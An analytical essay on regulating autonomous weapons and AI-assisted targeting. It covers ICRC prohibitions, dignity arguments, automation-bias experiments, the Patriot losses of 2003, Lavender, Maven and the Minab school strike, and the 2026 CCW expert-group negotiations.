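Since 2021, the ICRC has called for binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using such a weapon to firing blind. Commanders who don't know what will trigger the weapon cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects, both of which existing law requires. Likely examples are weapons that continue to learn after launch and some swarms, whose drones may together behave in ways that nobody planned. An abort button would help little, because the operator would not know when to press it.

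No weapon is perfectly predictable, so the scope of the prohibition depends on what "sufficiently" means. The ICRC asks for a reasonable degree of certainty but gives no figure. Its rule still bars users from launching a weapon whose effects they cannot predict, whereas the American directive lets officials decide how much uncertainty is appropriate.

The ICRC's other prohibition covers autonomous weapons that target people directly. It rests partly on how much context is needed to judge whether someone is a lawful target. Suppose two civilians steal rifles from a military base, one to sell them and the other to help the enemy. Only the second is a lawful target during the theft, but a sensor would register the same movements from both. Surrender is just as difficult to recognise. States do not even agree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate, and a soldier putting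 down a rifle may look like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier gains protection within seconds, possibly after the commander has launched the weapon. The ICRC warns that a swarm unable to recognise surrendering or wounded soldiers might leave no survivors, in breach of a separate rule.

States have drawn a similar line before, with landmines. They restricted them in 1980 and again in 1996, and most of them then decided that restrictions were not enough for mines that a person sets off. The 1997 treaty bans those mines but allows mines meant for vehicles. This precedent shows that states can ban a weapon's use against people and still allow its use against objects. It does not prove that restrictions would fail again, because a drone with a camera can discriminate better than a mine.

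How much a military would lose under the prohibition depends on the situation. A sentry gun in a fenced zone could wait a few seconds for a person to approve each shot. A unit facing an infantry assault while the enemy jams its radio links would lose more. The ICRC accepts that anti-personnel mines have persisted because military powers do not want to give them up before their rivals do. The same could happen with autonomous weapons, so the ICRC wants a ban before they are widespread. It repeated both demands in November 2026, Anews reported, after talks in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

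Neither prohibition covers the agents Davidovic worries about, because the ICRC's position excludes decision-support systems. If an agent picked out a person and a pilot then dropped the bomb, the weapon would not be autonomous. Stop Killer Robots tries to cover such agents by opposing any military tool that "reduces a person to a data point for killing".

### The argument from dignity

The legal case against targeting people would weaken if machines learned to recognise surrender, but the argument from dignity would not. *A Hazard to Human Rights*, a 2025 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, argues that autonomous weapons would threaten dignity even if they never made a mistake, because dignity depends on the process behind a killing as well as its result. The report quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, who held that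 a human being must decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost. A machine cannot do this because it does not understand what a life is worth and only applies criteria that its developers wrote before any particular killing was being considered.

In *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), Stop Killer Robots uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data and using that data to make decisions that harm them. In *Our policies*, it therefore demands a ban on autonomous weapons that target people "even when used with human control", so better oversight would not make these weapons acceptable to the campaign.

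One objection to the dignity argument is that war rarely treats people as individuals. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the individual soldiers in it. Supporters can answer that the gunner at least decides to kill the people who are there now, but so does a commander who sends an autonomous drone into the same trench for two minutes. The difference from the gunner is clearer when a drone searches for hours and kills someone whom nobody had in mind when it took off.

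The argument from dignity is harder to apply to tank crews. An autonomous weapon that recognises tanks also kills the people inside, and the ICRC (2021) acknowledges that ethical concerns could extend to crewed vehicles. Its prohibition would still allow such weapons. Campaigners can say that the weapon classifies a machine and not a human body. To be consistent, though, anyone arguing from dignity would have to restrict these weapons too or explain why the target profile matters so much when the crew is killed either way.

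Human Rights Watch also argues that compassion sometimes leads people to spare an enemy they could lawfully kill. The argument is partly that people would kill less than machines would. Compassion alone does not show this, because soldiers can also kill out of fear or revenge, which machines do not feel.

### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of military AI reply that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. They argue that autonomous weapons can be more precise than weapons under direct control and can follow the law better than frightened or exhausted soldiers. A commander might have to choose between an artillery strike on hour-old coordinates and a drone that examines the target on arrival and turns away if it detects children. If the drone's software is reliable, insisting on artillery would be hard to defend.

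The ICRC objects that comparing machines with humans is misleading, since a person launches the weapon in both cases. It would instead compare people who choose their targets with people who rely on a general target profile, and it expects the second group to make more mistakes. It adds that armed forces could use better sensors and guidance while still choosing the targets themselves. This is a good answer when a pilot has a working link and time to look. It does not settle the artillery case, where the alternative is also poorly informed. The ICRC also gives no figures for either side of its comparison.

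The claim is more plausible for decision-support systems, because software could search for signs of civilians that a hurried analyst would miss. But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. If a force makes 100 strikes and 10 per cent of them hit civilians by mistake, civilians are hit in 10 strikes. If AI halves the rate but allows 300 strikes, they are hit in 15. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Rotes Kreuz* (2026), the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, rejected talk of more humane and precise weapons in November 2026 and said that wars fought with the latest technology had led to indiscriminate destruction. Her warning about the total harm is fair, but it does not separate the effect of AI from the choices of the governments that used it.

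### What evidence would weaken the case

Davidovic's argument would be weaker if commanders could detect what an agent had left out. Researchers could test this by giving commanders files prepared by agents and files prepared by staff officers, removing a decisive piece of evidence from some of each, and recording how often the commanders asked for it. If they asked equally often with both, the claim that agents make approval meaningless would be hard to defend. The argument would also be weaker if investigators could reliably trace an agent's choice of evidence to a person's instructions.

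The ICRC's legal case against autonomous weapons that target people would weaken if, in realistic trials with smoke, darkness and enemy deception, the weapons recognised surrendering and wounded soldiers at least as reliably as troops do. Its case against unpredictable weapons would weaken if tests before deployment accurately predicted how learning systems behaved in the field.

To show that AI reduces civilian harm, armed forces would have to publish the total harm from comparable operations with and without it, along with the number of attacks. Such figures could justify lifting Human Rights Watch's moratorium for some systems. They would not persuade someone who believes that a machine wrongs the person it selects to kill, even when that person is a lawful target and nobody else is hurt.

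## Can people supervise at machine speed and scale?

Armed forces have not published figures that would show whether AI increases or reduces civilian harm. There is more evidence on a narrower question that matters to most of the frameworks: whether the person reviewing a machine's output notices when it is wrong. Reviewers may accept bad advice from a machine (automation bias) or reject good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion). Experiments have measured both failures, but only in simple tasks. Wartime cases are more realistic but don't provide error rates, because investigators study the mistakes that got through and rarely count those that operators caught.

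### Experiments with aircraft identification

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own forces' or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

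People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to defer to it. But the figures include people who corrected their own mistakes, so they measure willingness to follow advice, not how often the advice misled people.

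Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, isolated the harmful cases. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. (The paper also gives 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but those appear to be shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI was right.)

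Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The civilians had taken the test three years earlier, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. A person's AI background also didn't predict these errors once the analysis controlled for the other differences. The cadets may have been better at the task for reasons unrelated to their AI courses.

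The task was also easier for reviewers than most military work. Participants judged the aircraft themselves before they saw the advice, and the picture contained the answer. An officer using targeting software often sees the recommendation first and gets much of the supporting evidence from the same software. The scoring also seems to miss people who chose the wrong answer and then got the same answer from the AI, since they had no reason to switch.

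A similar problem affects the figures for algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easy rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Only about half of those rounds carried correct advice, so those figures would mean that nearly everyone who received it rejected it. More probably, most of these people had already given the right answer and kept it. Aversion can still be deadly. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down.

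Across all rounds, cadets changed their answers about equally often for the AI (6.5 per cent) and the human analyst (6.1 per cent). They did so nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when told that the adviser was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A commander told that a system passed its tests could be misled in the same way if the system is now working in conditions that the testers never tried.

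### The Patriot losses of 2003

American Patriot batteries fired in eleven engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three aircrew.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification equipment did not reply to the battery's signal, probably because it had lost power without alerting the aircrew. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew followed the rules for self-defence and fired.

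The British inquiry (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004) found many contributory causes. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley's review for the US Army, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), gives less than ten seconds. With a working radio, the crew might have been able to check in a minute, but almost certainly not in ten seconds.

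After this loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody would check again before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer only meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired once it was ready, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18. According to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), a military investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile. Several people could have caught the mistake, but they seem to have relied on much the same radar picture.

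The Defense Science Board (2005) blamed poor identification equipment, the lack of a shared picture of the airspace, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the period when Iraq fired the nine missiles. If the software had recognised all nine but mislabelled one sortie in 10,000, it would have shown crews about thirteen "missiles", of which four were friendly aircraft. Nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong, even though it identified 99.99% of sorties correctly.

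In Hawley's account, the Army and its suppliers bear more of the blame than the crews. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mislabel aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the fault and trainers did not teach crews about it. During a later test of software meant to prevent such losses, friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent". By 2017 the Army had added checks to the firing process and taught operators to question the system's labels. But Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

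Automation also did much of what the Army wanted. The Board judged eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required its own specific approval for every Patriot shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this. Patriot did not fire again in the campaign, but Iraq had also stopped launching missiles for it to intercept, so nobody learned how the extra approval would have affected missile defense.

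### Air defence beyond Patriot

Operators of air defence systems other than Patriot have also had too little time or information. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four cases in which such systems brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that automation has gradually left operators with a role that is small but impossibly complex. Operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question its choice.

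One case Bode and Watts examine is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian crew shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. The crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles, could not reach its superiors, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. The case is therefore good evidence that people identify targets badly under pressure, but weaker evidence against automation.

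Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, so their study cannot show how often operators prevent disasters. It does show that the problem extends beyond one badly trained army. They also warn that rigorous training, though necessary, will not solve the problem by itself.

### Lavender

Staff who prepare lists of targets usually have more time than an air defence crew, unless their commanders want many targets quickly. The best-known allegation of such haste concerns Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the person was male. The officers put the system's error rate at about 10 per cent. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking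 intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviews took only seconds is probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say Israel used Lavender as it did because of the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, stricter rules would help more than longer reviews, because a careful analyst would still approve a weakly supported name that met the required level. Outsiders cannot establish the review time or the error rate without the army's records.

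### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven had already reduced the number of people involved in targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite an assessment that about twenty people using Maven in one American corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. This makes targeting much more efficient, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

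On the first day, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. These facts are well established, although the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

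The explanation of how the school became a target comes mostly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, quoted at length in the Los Angeles Times. They said an intelligence record still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that staff fed it into Maven with other possible targets. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the department had cut most of the staff who did them.

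The Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report by late September, when these accounts appeared, so the public doesn't know who reviewed the target, for how long, or what part Maven played in recommending it. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Former military officials blamed people and outdated data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided to attack the school. It also cites the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

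Cooper's statement may be accurate, but it does not address the failure the officials described, in which people approved a target based on a false record while the evidence against it was in another system. A slower process run entirely by people could have made the same mistake. In August 2021, for example, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. If the officials are right, Maven's main effect in Minab was to speed up the path from the false record to an attack, while some staff assumed that the software was checking the record.

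### How much time and how many errors?

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Ten people working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each, but if they worked in two twelve-hour shifts, only five would be on duty at once and the time would fall to about seven minutes. In several studies of drone operators, performance fell when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Keeping reviewers within that limit would leave five minutes for each target.

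The number of reviewers can also be calculated from the time a good check takes. If each target takes an hour, the force needs 1,000 hours of review a day. A reviewer who is busy for 70 per cent of a twelve-hour shift supplies 8.4 hours, so the force needs about 119 reviewers.

None of this is an estimate of what happened in the Iran campaign. Staff had identified many targets long before it, including the Minab site, and the number of American reviewers is not public. But earlier preparation helps only if someone checks before the attack that the information is still true.

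More time reduces harm only if reviewers use it to find errors. Suppose 10 per cent of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong and reviewers catch a fifth of the errors. They stop 20 wrong targets and let 80 through. The table shows how many get through under other assumptions.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | If 10% of recommendations are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 8 |
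| 50% | 50 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |

The percentages in the table are hypothetical. The West Point cadets avoided switching to the AI's wrong answer in about 92 per cent of the relevant rounds, but using that figure in the table would be rash because they could see the aircraft for themselves. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Other evidence and human checks also affect which targets reach the list, so this does not imply that 40 per cent of its proposed targets are wrong.

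Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. If they reject a tenth of the 900 correct ones, 810 remain, along with the 80 wrong ones, so the share of wrong targets on the list falls only from 10 per cent to 9.

Extra reviewers help less than one might expect. If each reviewer catches a fifth of the errors earlier reviewers missed, it takes eleven to reduce 100 wrong targets to fewer than ten. If they all rely on the same false record, even eleven may catch none. The source of a reviewer's information therefore matters at least as much as the number of reviewers.

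A more accurate machine makes fewer errors but can make people worse at catching them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine may still be safer overall. If errors fall from 100 to 20 and reviewers catch a tenth of them instead of half, the number that get through drops from 50 to 18. Safety then depends mostly on the machine, so a force that relies on it needs to know how it performs in the conditions of the next operation.

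### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence on training is the most extensive, but it is mixed. The cadets resisted bad advice better than the civilians did, while Patriot crews continued to make mistakes after years of changes to their courses. Hawley thinks the kind of training matters and recommends long practice with difficult cases instead of drills that crews can memorize. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found gives some reason to worry that short introductory courses may bring people only to the level at which they defer most. Nobody has shown this directly; the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

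The evidence for interfaces that show uncertainty is weaker. The cadets relied less on an adviser described as still in testing, but the matched civilians hardly reacted to the description. A general warning like this also differs from a probability attached to each target. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encouraged users to think critically and check the output independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. In a case like Minab, a confidence score based on the false record might have been high. The date of the last check on the site, or a notice that another database contained conflicting information, would probably have been more useful.

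The case for fewer recommendations rests mainly on arithmetic. If the ten reviewers in two shifts received 250 targets instead of 1,000, they would have about 29 minutes for each instead of seven. Even if they still caught only a fifth of the errors, 20 wrong targets would get through instead of 80. Horowitz and Kahn provide a little indirect evidence, since their participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time and the aircraft was more hidden. But neither experiment varied how many cases each person reviewed. Fewer recommendations also have a military disadvantage. American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a shorter list could have left intact missiles that later killed people.

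Mandatory independent checks seem the most promising remedy for errors like the one in Minab because they can bring in information that the original reviewers lack, but the evidence for them is still thin. Officials could not say whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the school. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had caught or missed. Software might do this well, since comparing thousands of records for contradictions is tedious for people. But the check would not be independent if the software searched only the database that contained the mistake.

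A second approval may not catch mistakes either. The F/A-18 was lost under a procedure that commanders had introduced to give themselves a second look. Exercises with planted errors would show whether a check works.

### What this means for the frameworks

The findings weaken the case for any policy that treats a person's approval as sufficient protection, and give more support to demanding versions of meaningful human control. Article 36 asked for adequate information about the target and its surroundings, which the staff who approved the Minab strike appear to have lacked. The three abilities that Bode and Watts want operators to have would have helped in the Patriot cases too. But supporters of a rule that requires these abilities should acknowledge that it will sometimes require a slower attack or none at all.

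Last-second supervision often fails, which supports both Hepworth and colleagues' view that commanders should set a machine's purpose and limits in advance and Wood's case for control before launch. Minab is a problem for both positions, however, because the reported mistake was in the planning. A commander who draws a careful search area on an outdated map can send a drone to a school just as easily as an officer who approves an outdated target.

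Directive 3000.09's requirement for realistic tests against an adaptive enemy is sound, since testers had found Patriot's fault before the war. However, the directive exempts supervised defensive weapons like Patriot from senior review, and the review largely excludes software like Maven.

Davidovic's argument that AI agents displace human judgement remains untested. The cadets responded similarly to human and AI advice, but an aircraft's outline is much easier to check than an agent's choice among thousands of sources, so this result doesn't show whether agents make the problem worse.

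Davidovic's argument for automatic ship defences and Hawley's for automation against mass missile attacks both depend on what share of approaching objects are missiles. Software that is safe enough when nearly all of them are missiles can be dangerous when nearly all are friendly aircraft.

The evidence supports one part of Human Rights Watch's proposed moratorium, a limit on pace, when the attacker did not need to strike immediately. It does not show that every use of AI in targeting makes mistakes more likely, and a broad ban might also remove software that looks for reasons not to attack.

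## Must a person decide on each attack?

If people often miss a machine's mistakes when they have only seconds to check, armed forces can move the human decision earlier, when there is more time to think. A commander would choose the types of target, the area, the duration and the conditions, and the weapon would attack whatever fitted them. Alternatively, armed forces can keep a person at each engagement and slow the attack enough for that person to check it properly. States have debated this in Geneva for more than ten years, and in September 2026 they agreed on a text that settles part of the question.

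### A ship and a town

Human Rights Watch (2025) told the Geneva negotiators that people should exercise control at the time of an attack and not long before. Its main reason was proportionality, which requires someone to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, both of which can change quickly. Israel holds that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. The ICRC takes a position between these, holding that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon.

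Suppose six missiles approach a warship at 900 metres a second. The ship's radar detects them 30 kilometres away, and its guns have to hit them before they come within 3 kilometres, which leaves 30 seconds. An officer who takes 8 seconds over each approval has time to approve firing at only three. The ship would probably be sunk if a person had to decide on each engagement, and the requirement would protect few civilians if the nearest airliner is hundreds of kilometres away. The captain can make the important judgements beforehand, by checking the air traffic and limiting the guns to objects that fly like missiles.

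That judgement holds only while the facts behind it remain true. If the ship sails into a strait under a busy air route, many of the approaching objects will be airliners, and the captain has to decide again whether the guns may fire by themselves.

Now suppose a drone searches a town for an hour, looking for one model of armoured personnel carrier. At launch, the commander judges the risk to civilians from recent pictures of empty streets. Fifty minutes later, the drone finds a carrier parked beside people queuing for water. The carrier is a lawful target and the drone is within its permitted area and time, but the commander's judgement did not account for the queue. A person looking through the drone's camera could call off the attack. Waiting half a minute for that person would do little harm to the mission, since the drone can circle. But the enemy will try to jam the radio link, and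 if it succeeds, nobody can approve the attack and the drone would have to let the carrier go, which is a real military loss.

Those who prefer early decisions can tighten the limits. The commander could allow five minutes instead of an hour, and one street instead of the whole town. Each change brings the decision closer to the strike, until it is almost a decision on that particular attack. Limits can also apply to the type of target. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus, which becomes a military objective while it carries troops but may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes.

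The two cases differ in how much can change between the decision and the strike, and in the consequences of waiting. A sensible rule would require a person to decide again whenever the facts behind the last decision may have changed. That could mean once a watch over the open sea, but it means before nearly every strike in the town. Approval in the town would still be a weak safeguard if the person saw only what the drone's software highlighted.

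### How the wording changed

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties work by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch held 30 days of formal meetings. Its mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the experts could draft rules without deciding whether they would be legally binding.

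They worked from a draft that the chair kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December (the initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems), made "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary for lawful use. Under this draft, states should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
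- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it disables itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each strike, so the negotiators had moved away from the strictest answer by the end of 2025. They were arguing about how tight the earlier limits must be and whether people must keep some power over the weapon after launch.

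Israel, Russia and the United States had opposed the phrase itself, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a record of the 2025 talks by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will. Russia said the term had no general relation to international law and was open to subjective interpretation. The United States said the term was new and not a legal requirement, and objected to treating judgement and control as a single package.

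In the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows why the word order mattered. Israel said the original phrase encouraged people to read it as continuous human control while the weapon operates. Britain supported the change, arguing that armed forces control their weapons by many means, only some of them human, whereas the law requires a person's judgement. Pakistan feared that "control" without the word "human" would let someone argue that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach "human" to both words. Norway already regarded the original phrase as a major concession and was very sceptical of reversing it, but would consider doing so if the rest of the package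 preserved the substance.

The next sentence of the chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would be lawful. Norway objected that this made a determination before activation sufficient in every case, although Additional Protocol I requires constant care and therefore a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore answered with the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that Ireland's proposal didn't require constant control, only that someone be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon if the law calls for one.

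Israel wanted to delete the determination altogether, because it could imply that a person has to decide on each specific use.

Pakistan's delegate drew the most useful distinction in the debate, between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. The commander in the town may have studied the pictures and set the limits with great care, but if nobody can recall the drone, the commander has no capacity to act on the news that people are queuing beside the carrier. Under the Norwegian version, that would be a failure of control whenever the law required a new judgement. Under the Israeli version, it would be enough that the drone was used lawfully, however people had ensured this. On the ship, the two versions have much the same result, since little can change in 30 seconds. Norway's version is better for the town, and Norway's reply to Singapore shows that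 this version need not disarm the ship.

### What the experts agreed in September

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September, though the chair had stopped the clock that evening and the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. The following week he presented the result to the committee preparing the treaty's review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records his account and the reactions.

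The report makes control and human judgement necessary for complying with the law, and describes how people exercise them. Italy's delegate confirmed that people may do so directly or indirectly. The chair's summary does not require a person to approve each strike, so the ship's defences are acceptable in principle. The drone in the town is a harder case. The July draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final version keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. Whether a drone operating over a town for an hour meets that test would depend on what the commander could reasonably foresee, and states will reach different answers.

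The report's risk mitigation measures cover various stages of a weapon's life. They rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The measure on legal reviews of new weapons seems to have become stronger during 2026. The December text said that states "should" conduct these reviews, and *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported observers' complaints that this turned an obligation into advice. Hours before adoption, Türkiye listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must".

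The December text stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It called on states to provide interfaces that people can understand, training, and internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have been unlawful. The final report also includes measures on responsibility and accountability, but France said afterwards that experts still had to work out how to put accountability into practice.

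The report's definition of the weapons may be its most durable part, because states had failed for years to agree on one. It depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target or a specific group of targets. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained on 4 September that a specific group means something like a particular formation that those people have identified. "All carriers of this model" is a category within which the machine selects targets, so the drone in the town counts as autonomous.

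### What fell out of the text

According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations, and no longer contains the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" or "traceability". Its legal scope also narrowed from international law in general to international humanitarian law.

The last of these losses may be smaller than it sounds. The chair described the adopted standard as international law applicable in armed conflict, which resembles wording the United States had proposed. Norway had said that the US proposal would still cover human rights law wherever that law applies in war.

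Observers noticed in January that the December text omitted agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The July draft required all three, along with explainability, and the ICRC valued that paragraph because it gave practical form to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. By September the four requirements were gone. The requirement that people understand a weapon's anticipated effects partly makes up for the loss of predictability, since nobody can anticipate what an unpredictable weapon will do. Nothing similar makes up for the loss of traceability and explainability. If the drone in the town hits a water lorry, investigators need records of why its software mistook the lorry for a carrier, and the report gives them less support in demanding that the manufacturer build a recorder.

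Removing design and development matters because engineers decide at that stage what a weapon can recognise and whether anyone can recall it. The report still partly covers the earlier stages, because it includes legal reviews that take place before a weapon is used.

Another gap concerns weapons that change their own mission parameters. Türkiye commented on a clause about such weapons only hours before adoption, but France afterwards listed limits on these changes among the missing elements, so negotiators probably dropped or weakened the clause that evening. The clause would have stopped the drone from extending its search to the next district.

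Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the cuts, but does not assign each deletion to a government. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the two countries and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Austria said that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Israel also argued on the record for narrowing the legal scope, removing the passage on ethical considerations and treating the control measures as optional examples.

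### How governments received the report

Russia welcomed the report, saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. It said that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. If each state did so, however, the others would have no common standard for objecting to a bad choice.

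The United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. It wanted more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review, and suggested a mandate of several years, more sessions and specialist subgroups. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they carry out their obligations. Both legal questions matter, since software changes far more often than guns do, but a mandate of several years would postpone any binding rule.

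Austria said the result was well below its expectations. It wanted the review conference to order negotiations on a protocol, and argued that further discussion would not resolve what the experts had failed to resolve in their final week. Panama said the group should meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat itself.

Türkiye joined the consensus with many reservations. It holds that the word "must" reflects only obligations a state already has, which matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also holds that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. In its view, the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

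States agree on less than their shared wording suggests. Austria accepted the paragraphs as a foundation for a treaty, while Türkiye accepted the same paragraphs on condition that they were not one. Still, no government in the recorded debate defended a weapon over which people exercise no judgement at all. Nearly all the disagreement was about when people exercise that judgement and who may check it.

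### The review conference and the General Assembly

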